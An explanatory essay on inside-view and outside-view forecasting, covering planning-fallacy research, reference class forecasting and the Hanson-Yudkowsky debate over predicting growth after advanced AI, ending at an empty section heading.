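# Inside-View and Outside-View Reasoning about Far-Future Technologies

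## What are the inside view and the outside view?

The inside view and the outside view are two ways of making a forecast. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details of the case, such as its parts, its plan, and the causes that will speed or delay it. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets those details aside, looks up how similar cases turned out, and predicts that this one will go roughly the same way. Psychologists drew the distinction in the 1970s while studying why people misjudge how long their own projects will take. Writers on the long-term future later used it in arguments about technologies that do not yet exist or exist only in part, including molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build objects molecule by molecule), the emulation of whole brains on computers, and advanced artificial intelligence. Inside-view and outside-view forecasts of these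 technologies often differ widely, and people disagree about which deserve more trust.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, illustrates the difference with a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed syllabus, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked each member to write down privately how long it would take to hand in a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years and clustered around two. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox could think of quite a few, of which about 40 percent had never finished. He could recall none of the others taking less than seven years or more than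 ten, and he ranked the present team slightly below average. The members talked for a few minutes and then carried on as before. The book took eight more years, by which time the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used it.

Fox's own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. He knew the history but had not connected it with the forecast until somebody asked. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the final eight years a fluke, and does not count it as evidence for the outside view. He claims only that a forecaster can use a well-chosen set of past cases to find roughly where the answer lies, and that the estimate of two years was far too short.

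The inside view anchors a prediction on plans and scenarios for the case in question, while the outside view bases it on the statistics of the past. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) set out this distinction for students of business decisions in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. They argued that people tend to neglect those statistics because they treat each problem as unique. The inside view can still be careful, and the consultancy McKinsey, in *Better forecasting for large capital projects*, includes in it the study of obstacles and the extrapolation of current trends, as well as the plan itself. Dan Lovallo, interviewed in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, dates the two terms to about 1993. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) had already contrasted an "internal" with an "external" approach in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency.

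Kahneman and Tversky traced the weakness of the internal approach to the way small risks add up. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out, the weather stays good, and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. If each of a plan's ten independent steps has a 95 percent chance of going smoothly, the chance that all ten do is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. Planners who add a margin for delay usually add too little, because they stay too close to their first estimate. The external approach needs no list of mishaps, because the time earlier projects took already includes their delays, even those with causes nobody foresaw.

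### Experiments on the planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured it among 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. The students who finished during the study had predicted that they would need 33.9 days on average, but they took an average of 55.5. The researchers had also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

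Although the students' predicted times were wrong, their forecasts were still a good guide to who would finish before whom. Students who predicted they would take longer generally did, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence who later became a leading participant in the dispute over far-future forecasts, describes several more results in his essay *Planning Fallacy*. In one study, Buehler's group asked students for the dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 percent sure they would finish an academic project. Only 13, 19 and 45 percent of them finished by those dates. In another, Japanese students finished their essays about a day before the deadline. They had expected to finish earlier, even though they said they usually finished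 such work a day before the deadline.

Buehler and colleagues had students speak their thoughts aloud as they predicted when they would finish a school project. On average, 71 percent of a student's remarks described the plan and its likely progress, while 7 percent concerned past experience and 3 percent concerned possible problems.

If people are optimistic because they imagine their plans going smoothly, imagining those plans in more detail should make them more optimistic. The same group tested this in a Christmas-shopping experiment, which Yudkowsky also describes. The researchers asked some people to set out exactly where, when and how they would do their shopping, and asked others only when they expected to finish. Those with detailed plans expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and the others about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so planning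 in detail made people's forecasts more optimistic without making them finish earlier.

However, detail does not always make forecasts worse. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reviews attempts to improve forecasts by splitting a task into smaller parts, and the results are mixed: some studies found less bias, others no effect. In the paper's own four experiments, people who planned backward from the finish predicted later completion times than people who planned forward. So the bias seems to come less from the amount of detail than from imagining a story that runs straight from start to success. The review also distinguishes the hours a task will take from the date it will be finished, which people predict less accurately. Much of what a plan leaves out is outside the task, such as interruptions and competing demands.

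The obvious remedy is to remind people of their record. Buehler and colleagues tested this on 123 students, who had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial lasting about an hour. A control group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how they had done on similar assignments. A third group recalled this too, then worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern and described how that might happen.

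| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recall alone did little. Linking the past to the present removed the optimism, but the individual forecasts missed by as much as before and were now as likely to be too late as too early. This helps someone who oversees hundreds of projects and needs an accurate total more than it helps someone making a single forecast. The experiment is also evidence against relying on the past record alone. Yudkowsky advises planners to ask how long similar projects took and to ignore whatever is special about their own. The students reported that they typically finished about a day before a deadline, but if they had predicted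 the same this time, they would on average have been far too pessimistic.

### Base rates, priors and expected value

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question, and a base rate is how often some outcome occurred within it. Fox's reference class was teams that had set out to write a curriculum from scratch, and his base rate of failure was 40 percent. The forecaster starts with the figure for the reference class and then adjusts it for the details of the case, as in a simpler example from Kahneman. Someone guessing a woman's height, knowing only that she lives in New York City, should guess the average for women there, and should raise the guess on learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team.

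A prior is the probability that a person holds before considering some piece of evidence. It often comes from a base rate, but it can also come from another source, such as a physicist's calculation. Kahneman and Tversky distinguish base-rate data, which describe outcomes in similar cases, from priors, which are defined by coming before the new evidence, whatever their content.

Suppose a team takes Fox's base rate as its prior and then updates on evidence. Its odds of finishing start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If a signed printing contract is twice as common among teams that go on to finish as among teams that fail, a team with one should double its odds to 3 to 1, a 75 percent chance of finishing. Evidence that is equally common in both groups should not change the odds, however vivid it is.

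The expected value of a project is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a finished textbook is worth 100 units and each year of work subtracts 10. The team's own forecast is two years and ignores the possibility of failure, so it values the project at 100 − 20 = 80. Fox's figures give a 60 percent chance of a finished book after eight years, worth 100 − 80 = 20, and a 40 percent chance of no book. If a failed project also takes eight years, it is worth −80. The expected value is then 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (−80) = −20, which is an average and not the value of either outcome. The team should go ahead on the first forecast and give up on the second.

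### Correcting an intuitive forecast

Most forecasters know something about the specific case and something about the class it belongs to, and want to use both. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a five-step method for combining the two kinds of information.

1. Choose a reference class with outcomes that the expert knows or can estimate. The choice is often hard: a publisher forecasting a novel's sales could compare it with the author's other books, with books on the same topic, or with hardcover novels in general.
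2. Estimate the average outcome in the class and how widely outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case.
4. Judge how predictable such cases are. The measure is the correlation, r, between past predictions and outcomes. An expert without records can ask how often she would correctly say which of two cases will do better. If that share is p, then 2p − 1 is a rough substitute for r.
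5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average, using the formula

forecast = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In their example, books of a certain kind sell 4,000 copies on average, and an expert expects one such book to sell 12,000. She believes she could tell which of two manuscripts would sell more 80 percent of the time, so r is about 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

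An editor who finds a manuscript better than 95 percent of its rivals tends to predict sales in the top 5 percent. That would be right only if impressions predicted sales perfectly. If impressions were unrelated to sales, the best guess for every book would be the average. When impressions predict sales imperfectly, under the usual assumptions of linear regression, a book the editor rates two standard deviations above average will, on average, sell only 2r standard deviations above average. The formula therefore multiplies the gap between the intuitive prediction and the average by r.

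If the textbook team's class average is eight years, its intuitive estimate is two years and r is 0.3, the forecast is 8 + 0.3 × (2 − 8) = 6.2 years. The result depends heavily on r, which is an assumption here. With r at 0, the forecast would be eight years, and with the 0.77 from the thesis study, it would be 3.4. The team would have no good reason to use 0.77, though, because those students were near the end of a well-defined task and the team had barely begun the textbook.

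Even 6.2 years is shorter than any completion time that Fox could recall. The formula assumes that the intuitive estimate reflects the case's rank within its class, but two years is outside the range of seven to ten years that the other teams took. Fox did rank the team a little below average, and correcting from that rank would give a forecast slightly above eight years. An average of completion times also leaves out the 40 percent of teams that never finished, so the chance of failure has to be forecast separately.

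Kahneman and Tversky gave a matching rule for the range around a forecast. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case should be √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for its class. When r is 0.3, the range is still 95 percent as wide, so a modest ability to predict removes very little uncertainty. They offered the whole procedure as suggestions that nobody had yet evaluated systematically. They also conceded an expert's likely objection, that corrected forecasts stay near the average and will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They replied that a fallible forecaster who tries to catch the few exceptional cases will wrongly label many ordinary ones exceptional, and they judged that in most situations these errors outweigh the benefit.

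### Reference class forecasting for large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large construction projects, turned the outside view into a working method for planners. In reference class forecasting, planners collect the outcomes of comparable finished projects and base the new forecast on their distribution. *The outside view*, an online chapter on forecasting, describes the database of major projects that Flyvbjerg built for this purpose and reports that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51 percent. The simplest version of the method uses the class average as the forecast, without adjustment.

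The total costs of a tunnel and a tramway have little in common, but Kahneman and Tversky had pointed out that the percentage by which projects exceed their budgets can be compared across quite different technologies. If similar projects had overrun by 40 percent on average, a planner with an estimate of $1 billion would budget $1.4 billion. The correction works whether the original estimate was an honest mistake or, as Buehler and colleagues say may happen with public works, was kept low deliberately to win political approval. The Sydney Opera House, which planners expected to open in 1963 for $7 million, opened in 1973 in a scaled-down version for $102 million. The planner does not have to separate mistakes from deliberate underestimates, because the record of past overruns includes the effects of both.

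Decision makers have used the method for the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail line, according to *The outside view*, but that doesn't show that it works. Wiese and colleagues report better evidence from tests on large construction projects, which support the method's effectiveness in reducing delays and cost overruns. However, Flyvbjerg, the method's chief advocate, is an author of both studies they cite. Wiese and colleagues add that such strategies apply best in the "relatively rare" situations where a forecaster can readily find a class of comparable projects.

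Repeated experience helps people judge how confident to be, as well as estimate averages. When people give a range that they are 98 percent sure contains some quantity, the true value should fall outside it about 2 percent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky found that in most studies it fell outside more than 25 percent of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, and their ranges contained the true value about as often as they should. They see the same patterns repeatedly and learn the outcome within a day. Railway builders get slower feedback, but they can still consult a long list of completed railways. Kahneman and Tversky contrasted such cases with "essentially unique" problems, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukemia, where an expert has little to go on except the details of the case. A forecaster asking when molecular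 nanotechnology or brain emulation will arrive has no list of completed programs to average.

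## Do base rates apply to a technology without precedent?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that someone forecasting a technology without precedent should still look for a base rate, because even a crude one usually improves on reasoning from the details. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that base rates work only when the new case closely resembles the old ones, and that no past event is similar enough to the arrival of a self-improving artificial intelligence. They argued about this on and off from 2005 to 2013, first on a mailing list and later in blog posts and comments.

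Hanson began with *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), a message to extropy-chat, a mailing list whose members discussed future technologies. He quoted a review of Kahneman and Tversky's work and asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation would come about instead of looking at how long similar innovations took.

Yudkowsky replied in the same thread that nobody could take an outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought the method needed data that were nearly independent and identically distributed, meaning that the same process produces every case and no case affects another. He regarded anything looser as an analogy, and people tend to pick their analogies after deciding what the answer ought to be. He did not think the inside view could supply a date either, and wrote that anyone who tried to put a number on it was "just... plain... screwed."

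Hanson suggested a reference class that would cover even an unprecedented event: all the times someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it. A researcher could count how many of these events happened and measure how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what the count would show. There was no ready-made list of such predictions, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what belonged on it, and would most easily remember the cases that suited his thesis. Kahneman's textbook team, by contrast, obviously belonged with other teams writing a curriculum.

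Hanson accepted that people can bias a result by choosing which cases to leave out. But he thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view would be a big improvement. He pointed to simple linear models, which add up a few factors with fixed weights and often beat expert judgment, even though the world isn't linear. These models support his view less than they seem to, because researchers tested them on repeated expert judgments, such as medical ones, where they could check many similar cases against known outcomes.

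Hanson's blog post *Beware the Inside View* (2007) gives an everyday example. While doing a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle, he several times felt sure that he had tried every place a piece could go. He was inclined to think that many pieces were missing, but overruled himself because that seemed so unlikely. One piece turned out to be missing. Hanson concluded that most ways of overcoming bias, perhaps all, work by letting an outside view overrule an inside view, and he asked which outside views are valid. People who do jigsaws know roughly how often a puzzle lacks dozens of pieces, but they have no such experience of new kinds of minds.

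### Extrapolating from past jumps in growth

Hanson proposed a base rate for this case in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). "Singularity" is a loose name for a future burst of technological change, usually one that AI sets off. Hanson treated it as the next in a series of jumps to faster growth. He counted perhaps four so far: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Each began a "growth mode", a long period in which some quantity doubled at a fairly steady rate, much faster than in the previous mode.

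Yudkowsky lists the figures in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. The number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860 years. The economy has doubled faster since about 1730, at first taking 58 years and now about 15.

The simplest extrapolation assumes that the next jump will speed growth up by the same factor as an earlier one:

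next doubling time = current doubling time ÷ speed-up factor

The farming economy grew about 267 times as fast as the hunting economy (230,000 ÷ 860). If the next jump were as large, the economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to about 20 days. The estimate changes if a different past jump is used.

| Past jump | Speed-up factor | Next doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
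| Hunting to farming | 230,000 ÷ 860 ≈ 267 | 3 weeks | 230,000-fold |
| Animal brains to hunting | 34,000,000 ÷ 230,000 ≈ 148 | 5 weeks | 900-fold |
| Farming to industry, current pace | 860 ÷ 15 ≈ 57 | 3 months | 14-fold |
| Farming to industry, early pace | 860 ÷ 58 ≈ 15 | 1 year | 2-fold |

The longest doubling time is 18 times the shortest, and compounding produces the huge differences in the last column. The choice between 58 and 15 years depends on whether the industrial mode had already reached a steady growth rate in the 18th century. If growth was still speeding up then, 15 is the better figure. The animal brains row is the least comparable because it measures brain size, while the others measure population or output.

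Hanson's published answers also vary. His June 1998 message *Long-Run Growth Trends* said that the economy might move within about 50 years to a mode with a doubling time between one month and four years. His paper *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) found that each mode had grown about a hundred times as fast as the last, which "weakly suggests" a new one within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. Hanson's data for the distant past came from the economist Brad De Long's history of world product, which was built partly from population estimates. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he put the jump from farming to industry at a factor of about 60, which would imply a doubling time of three months. *Outside View of Singularity*, from the same year, gives a week to a month, and Yudkowsky attributes an estimate of one to two weeks to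 him. Going from 15 years to one week requires a speed-up of about 780, nearly three times the largest factor in the table, so dividing 15 years by the table's factors does not give a doubling time that short.

The same data give a rough estimate of when the next jump is due. On the dates in Yudkowsky's list, hunting lasted 8.7 doublings and farming 7.5. If the current mode also lasts about eight doublings, at 15 years each, it will last 120 years. Hanson wrote in 1998 that it had already lasted about a century, which would put its end at around 2020. This fits his remark in 2008 that the next transition was perhaps overdue and would be substantially overdue in a century. But because the estimate rests on only two completed modes, a delay of some decades would be weak evidence against it.

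*A note on historical economic growth* quotes a later version of Hanson's paper, in which he wrote that his conclusion holds if one takes the model of successive growth modes seriously and if the next transition is likely to resemble the earlier ones. Yudkowsky disputed the second condition.

### Draws from the same barrel

Yudkowsky replied within days in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue based on an argument in Plato's *Phaedo*. The argument is that sleeping and waking are opposites that come from each other, and life and death are opposites too, so the living must come from the dead and souls must survive in Hades. Yudkowsky has Plato defend this as an outside view. When an invented opponent, Phaecrinon, objects that sleep and death are different processes, Plato answers that managers of late software projects also say their project is different.

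Phaecrinon replies that Kahneman's team ran into the same kinds of delay as other textbook teams, and that Christmas shopping changes little from year to year. Sleep and death share no such mechanism. Someone could just as easily compare life to a candle, which burns out and does not light again the next day. Phaecrinon also points out that engineers can calculate how a new bridge or a moon lander will behave before anyone has built one like it, because they understand the parts.

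In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Plato makes some good replies. He argues that the outside view itself recommends trusting engineers, because they have a long record of successful calculations, and that people without such a record cannot claim the same trust. He also points out that a poor comparison may be the best one available. Someone who has watched only humans sleep may do best to start from the human figure when guessing how long a cat will sleep. Phaecrinon has no answer to Plato's closing point, which is that two people who argue about causes may find it easier to agree and still both be wrong.

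In 2010 Yudkowsky stated his condition more exactly. A base rate is reliable when there are many past cases, the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other, and similar forces are at work in all of them. Essays by students who usually finish a day before the deadline meet this condition, so a forecaster can ignore the students' reasons for expecting to finish the next one earlier.

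Yudkowsky found Hanson's extrapolation interesting but did not accept it. He objected more strongly to the idea that a forecaster should stop at the extrapolation and distrust any argument about what happens inside a self-improving AI. Hanson had warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next singularity as an exception, and had suggested that people prefer inside views because these let them show off their knowledge. Yudkowsky argued that experiments on homework can justify ignoring a student's excuses, but that a few events spread over hundreds of millions of years do not justify ignoring arguments about AI.

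The barrel condition, taken literally, weakens Hanson's argument less than it seems to. Hunting, farming and industry differ greatly from one another, so a new mode could also differ greatly from them and still meet the condition. Yudkowsky makes a stronger point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which observes that people with essentially the same kind of brain produced all the technological progress in known history. All three modes had that in common, and AI would change it.

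A varied class also gives a wide forecast. Suppose that the three largest factors in the table are independent draws from a single lognormal distribution, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. The standard 95 percent prediction interval for the next doubling time then runs from about one day to more than five years. So even if the next jump comes from the same distribution, the record supports predicting much faster growth far better than it supports a range as narrow as a week to a month. Yudkowsky made the same complaint without the statistics. He didn't think anyone should be able to say that the next doubling time would be between a month and a year, but he admitted that this amounted to saying "I don't know, so you can't know either," an argument he considered suspicious.

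### The weak inside view

In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the right forecasting method depends on the problem. Engineers who can predict every part precisely can use a "strong inside view" to calculate the behaviour of something new, such as the path of the first moon rocket. The outside view does better for tasks that resemble many earlier ones and that people tend to be too optimistic about. When the underlying causes have changed, he thought the outside view fails too, and the best remaining method is the weak inside view. The forecaster models the causal process and draws only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the evidence clearly favours one side.

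Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 to 24 months. In 2008 he would not have bet against anyone who extended the trend to 2015. But he objected when the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. The trend had been produced by engineers thinking at human speed. If minds that thought a million times as fast took over the work, Yudkowsky expected progress to speed up, but he would not say by how much or whether growth would still be exponential.

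One reader objected that computers already helped to design chips, and that because each generation was harder to design than the last, it took more and more machine help just to keep the doubling time steady. The reader added that nobody had thought of this in advance, and that people who had bet on progress faster or slower than Moore's Law had generally done badly. Yudkowsky answered that a mind running a million times as fast as a human one would have ten million years of thinking time in a decade, and he found it absurd that chips would improve only a hundredfold in that time. He said he did not know how to take the disagreement further than that.

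That is awkward for Yudkowsky, who had recommended causal reasoning partly because people can settle disputes about causes more easily than disputes about analogies. Here the two sides agreed on the causes but disagreed about their relative strength, which neither could measure. Another reader complained that a forecast without dates is hard to refute, since its author can always say that the event has not happened yet. Yudkowsky replied that he still had no dates to give. He also thought it would be interesting to know which method had done better when a trend and a causal argument conflicted in the past, but he could not think of a historical case.

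### The Lucas critique

By 2013 Yudkowsky had found a precedent for his argument in economics. In the 1970s economists had relied on the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. The pattern came from a period when the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When it abandoned that goal to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued more generally that a past regularity can fail when policy changes the conditions that produced it, so economists should model the deeper factors that stay the same, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

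Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's Law by supposing that the researchers themselves run on the computers they design. Human researchers double computing speed every 18 months. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, and the one after that takes 4.5. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36, so computing speed would become infinite after 36 months. The continuous version gives the same kind of result. If *s* is the time that the researchers experience and computing speed grows as e^s, then their own clock runs at the rate

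ds/dt = e^s, which gives a computing speed of 1/(c − t)

where *t* is calendar time and *c* is the date at which speed becomes infinite.

Yudkowsky did not believe these numbers, because chips would run into physical limits. He kept only the qualitative conclusion that progress should be faster than the old trend. He offered an extreme case to anyone who would rather trust the measured trend than unmeasured quantities such as "difficulty" and "knowledge". A mind running a million times as fast as a human one does a year's thinking in 31 seconds. In 18 calendar months it could do one and a half million years of thinking, and it would be unlikely to need all of that to design the next chip.

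He also had a partial answer to the objection that chips keep getting harder to design. Intel had spent exponentially more money and research time on each generation of processors, but computing power had doubled in less time than the spending had. He argued that human engineers would have progressed much more slowly if difficulty had been rising fast enough to cancel out the gains from faster researchers.

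The Lucas critique gives a good reason to doubt a trend once its causes change, but it does not show what will replace the trend. Economists could compare the Phillips curve before and after policy changed, but when Yudkowsky wrote, nobody had a record of chip design by fast artificial minds to compare with the human record. He acknowledged that the difficulty of improving chips is hard to observe directly and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, but he denied that this made a reference class the better choice.

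Yudkowsky thought Hanson's forecast underestimated the change. Hanson expected the next growth mode to come from software copies of human brains, which people could produce as fast as they could buy computers. Yudkowsky thought this left out faster, larger and better-designed minds. Hanson replied to a draft of the paper that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible, since models usually have to neglect something important. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the omissions in this case all biased the result in the same direction.

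### Hanson's test for new abstractions

Hanson objected mainly to the concepts underlying Yudkowsky's causal story. In late 2008 the two had debated whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to take over the world, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson argued there that every forecast relies on abstractions, which keep some details and drop others. A person needs a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. No feature of the hammer is deep or superficial in itself, so an abstraction should be judged by whether it suits the purpose.

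Abstractions are easy to invent, so Hanson wanted people to test new ones on nearby cases, which they know well and where they can check the results. For distant matters such as future AI, he thought they should rely on concepts that have worked well nearby. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. He therefore preferred ideas from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tried out over decades. Yudkowsky reasoned mainly about "optimization", roughly the power of a process to search for and hit small targets among many possibilities. He had developed this approach largely on his own, and few other analysts had used it.

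Yudkowsky answered that people also need causal reasoning to choose an abstraction. Hanson had written that how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. A thin pin ten feet long has little of either, but anyone who imagines packing it can see that it would be a nuisance to carry. Similarly, grouping farming, industry and self-improving AI together as "singularities" assumes much of what Hanson wanted to prove. Hanson said that he thought of the transitions as sudden speed-ups in growth. But a series of only speed-ups can't be used to estimate how likely growth is to speed up rather than stay the same or slow down.

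The test is also difficult to apply to Hanson's own forecast. Economists had tested their theories on economies run by people, so an economy run by machines is far from the cases that support them. When Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions a model could take on before it stopped counting as tested, Hanson said there was no sharp line. He wanted forecasters to adjust their confidence according to how thoroughly an idea had been tested and how far the new application was from the tested cases. On that reading, the test lowers confidence in both men's forecasts, but more so in Yudkowsky's, because his concepts had less of a track record in any field.

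In his comments on *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson agreed that the two views lie on a continuum. Outside views use abstractions based on easily seen features that are widely known to be useful, while inside views use more internal abstractions and longer chains of inference. The key question is how well grounded the abstractions are. A forecast based on growth statistics therefore differs in degree from one based on how an AI works, and a forecaster can give weight to both.

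Hanson also denied that he had tried to end the discussion. He had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and his replies had gone well beyond one projection from past growth. He wrote that many kinds of argument tend to be weak, and that a person can point this out without refusing to hear them. He suggested that both sides talk frankly about the reliability and track record of their abstractions, and that Yudkowsky say what "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out and why that is acceptable. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to stop discussion, but maintained that he had done so in the 2008 post by treating disagreement as a sign of vanity. Hanson is right that a person can doubt a kind of evidence and still examine it. But Yudkowsky's complaint about the post was fair, because warning people that any reply will be an excuse discourages them from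 replying.

### Where they still differed

Despite their dispute, Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky agreed on several points, which he listed in November 2008. Both expected machine intelligence to have an almost unprecedented impact and to arrive, more likely than not, within a century. Both also held that mathematics and deep insight can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies, and that long-term historical trends are suggestive of the future, but not strongly so. Hanson also gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his growth series would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky said that he lacked the data for numerical predictions like Hanson's.

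Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether one AI could suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Hanson's estimate drew on another pattern in his series: with each new growth mode, those who started it gained a smaller advantage over everyone else. Britain, for example, began the industrial revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe.

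Hanson offered three explanations for this pattern. A doubling now takes fewer generations, so a head start lasts for fewer generations. People have become better at sharing information, which helps others catch up. Economies also depend on each other more, so a small group finds it harder to displace the rest. One reader replied that AI might break the pattern, because a company can keep its program on its own servers, where it would be much harder for rivals to copy than a farming method or a machine. Counting past transitions can't settle this disagreement, because it is about causes. Hanson's outside view includes a good deal of causal reasoning, much as Yudkowsky said it must.

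If Yudkowsky had to compare the arrival of self-improving AI to anything, he would choose the origin of life, after which the descendants of a single replicating molecule spread across the Earth. Hanson compared it to the arrival of farming and industry, which benefited many groups. Each comparison supports its author's forecast, and Yudkowsky called this stalemate "reference class tennis".

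## Which reference class should a forecaster use?

Hanson and Yudkowsky had run into what philosophers call the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes, the same outcome is common in some and rare in others, and the data don't determine which class is right. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this affects every theory of probability that gives people real guidance about what to expect, although philosophers usually treat it as a difficulty for people who define probability as frequency. He thought part of the puzzle disappears if all probabilities are conditional. A man then has one chance of dying this year given his age and another given his medical history, and neither is the true one. Hájek conceded that a practical problem remains, because an insurer still has to choose which figure to use.

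Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, adapt Hájek's definition of the reference class problem, which arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more frequent in one than in the other. They illustrate it with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Ten attendees were former boy scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred, who attended, is the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent if he is treated as an attendee, 10 percent as a former scout and 33 percent as a Canadian. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but the narrowest class here, Canadian former scouts, contains only Alfred.

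These particular counts settle the question by logic, not by frequency. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so someone must be both, and that can only be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the percentages would be almost the same, but the counts would no longer settle the question.

Roth and Tolbert argue that data can resolve such disagreements when someone makes thousands of predictions. Suppose two models forecast which hospital patients will be readmitted, and for the same 1,000 patients one gives an average chance of 20 percent and the other 40 percent. Those patients form a reference class, so the hospital can count how many return and correct whichever model was wrong. The two models' forecasts can't keep differing widely across many patients if both fit the record, but they can still differ for a single patient. Forecasts of advanced AI's arrival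 can differ in the same way because it is a single event. A forecaster could test a method on many other technologies, but would first have to decide which are similar enough to AI to count.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky wrote *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* partly in reply to taw, a contributor to the forum LessWrong. Taw's reference class for the singularity was beliefs that a new world is coming, whether good or evil. Taw counted none that had ever come true and concluded that people should dismiss this one too. Hanson's reference class was past jumps in growth. Yudkowsky's consisted of the origin of life and the point when human designers began to do what only evolution had done before. He concluded that anyone who expects things to carry on much as usual will look far too conservative.

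A forecaster can use the three classes to address two different questions. Taw's class consists of predictions, so it could show how often such predictions come true. Hanson's and Yudkowsky's consist of changes that did happen, so they can suggest what the arrival of advanced AI would be like but not how likely it is. Someone could consistently believe that most promised new worlds never appear and that advanced AI, if it did arrive, would resemble the industrial revolution. This doesn't resolve the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, who disagree about what the arrival would be like.

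Taw's zero also depends on how the class is defined, and a slightly different definition can make a seemingly hopeless idea look promising. Several readers pointed out that the industrial revolution did bring a new world, and that some people at the time saw it coming. One put taw's scepticism in the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past" and gave that class a success rate of zero too. Taw had also dismissed cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them, because every earlier promise of eternal life had failed. A reader instead grouped cryonics with heart transplants and CPR, as a way of bringing people back from what doctors had once considered irreversible death.

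A reference class is informative when its defining feature is correlated with the causes of the outcome, as it was for Kahneman's curriculum teams. Taw compares cryonics to religious promises of eternal life, which also appeal to people who are afraid of dying. The comparison is a good reason to suspect that people believe in cryonics too readily, but it is weak evidence about whether frozen brain tissue keeps the information needed to revive a person.

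Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed again in the comments, about which reference class to use for meeting aliens. Hanson thought the obvious class was previous examples of contact. Yudkowsky asked why a forecaster should not instead note that contacts have become more peaceful as technology has advanced, and extend that trend to predict very peaceful aliens. He thought that people in such cases choose a class to suit their conclusion, as he had told Hanson in 2005, and then call the result an outside view.

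Waiting for the outcome may not settle an argument over which reference class to use. If one AI suddenly outgrows everything else, Yudkowsky wrote, people will say that it resembled the origin of life and not the invention of agriculture. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say the reverse, and if nothing happens, they will compare the forecasts to biblical prophecy. A single result can show which forecast was right, but not whether the forecaster had a good reason for choosing that reference class.

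### What people mean by "the outside view"

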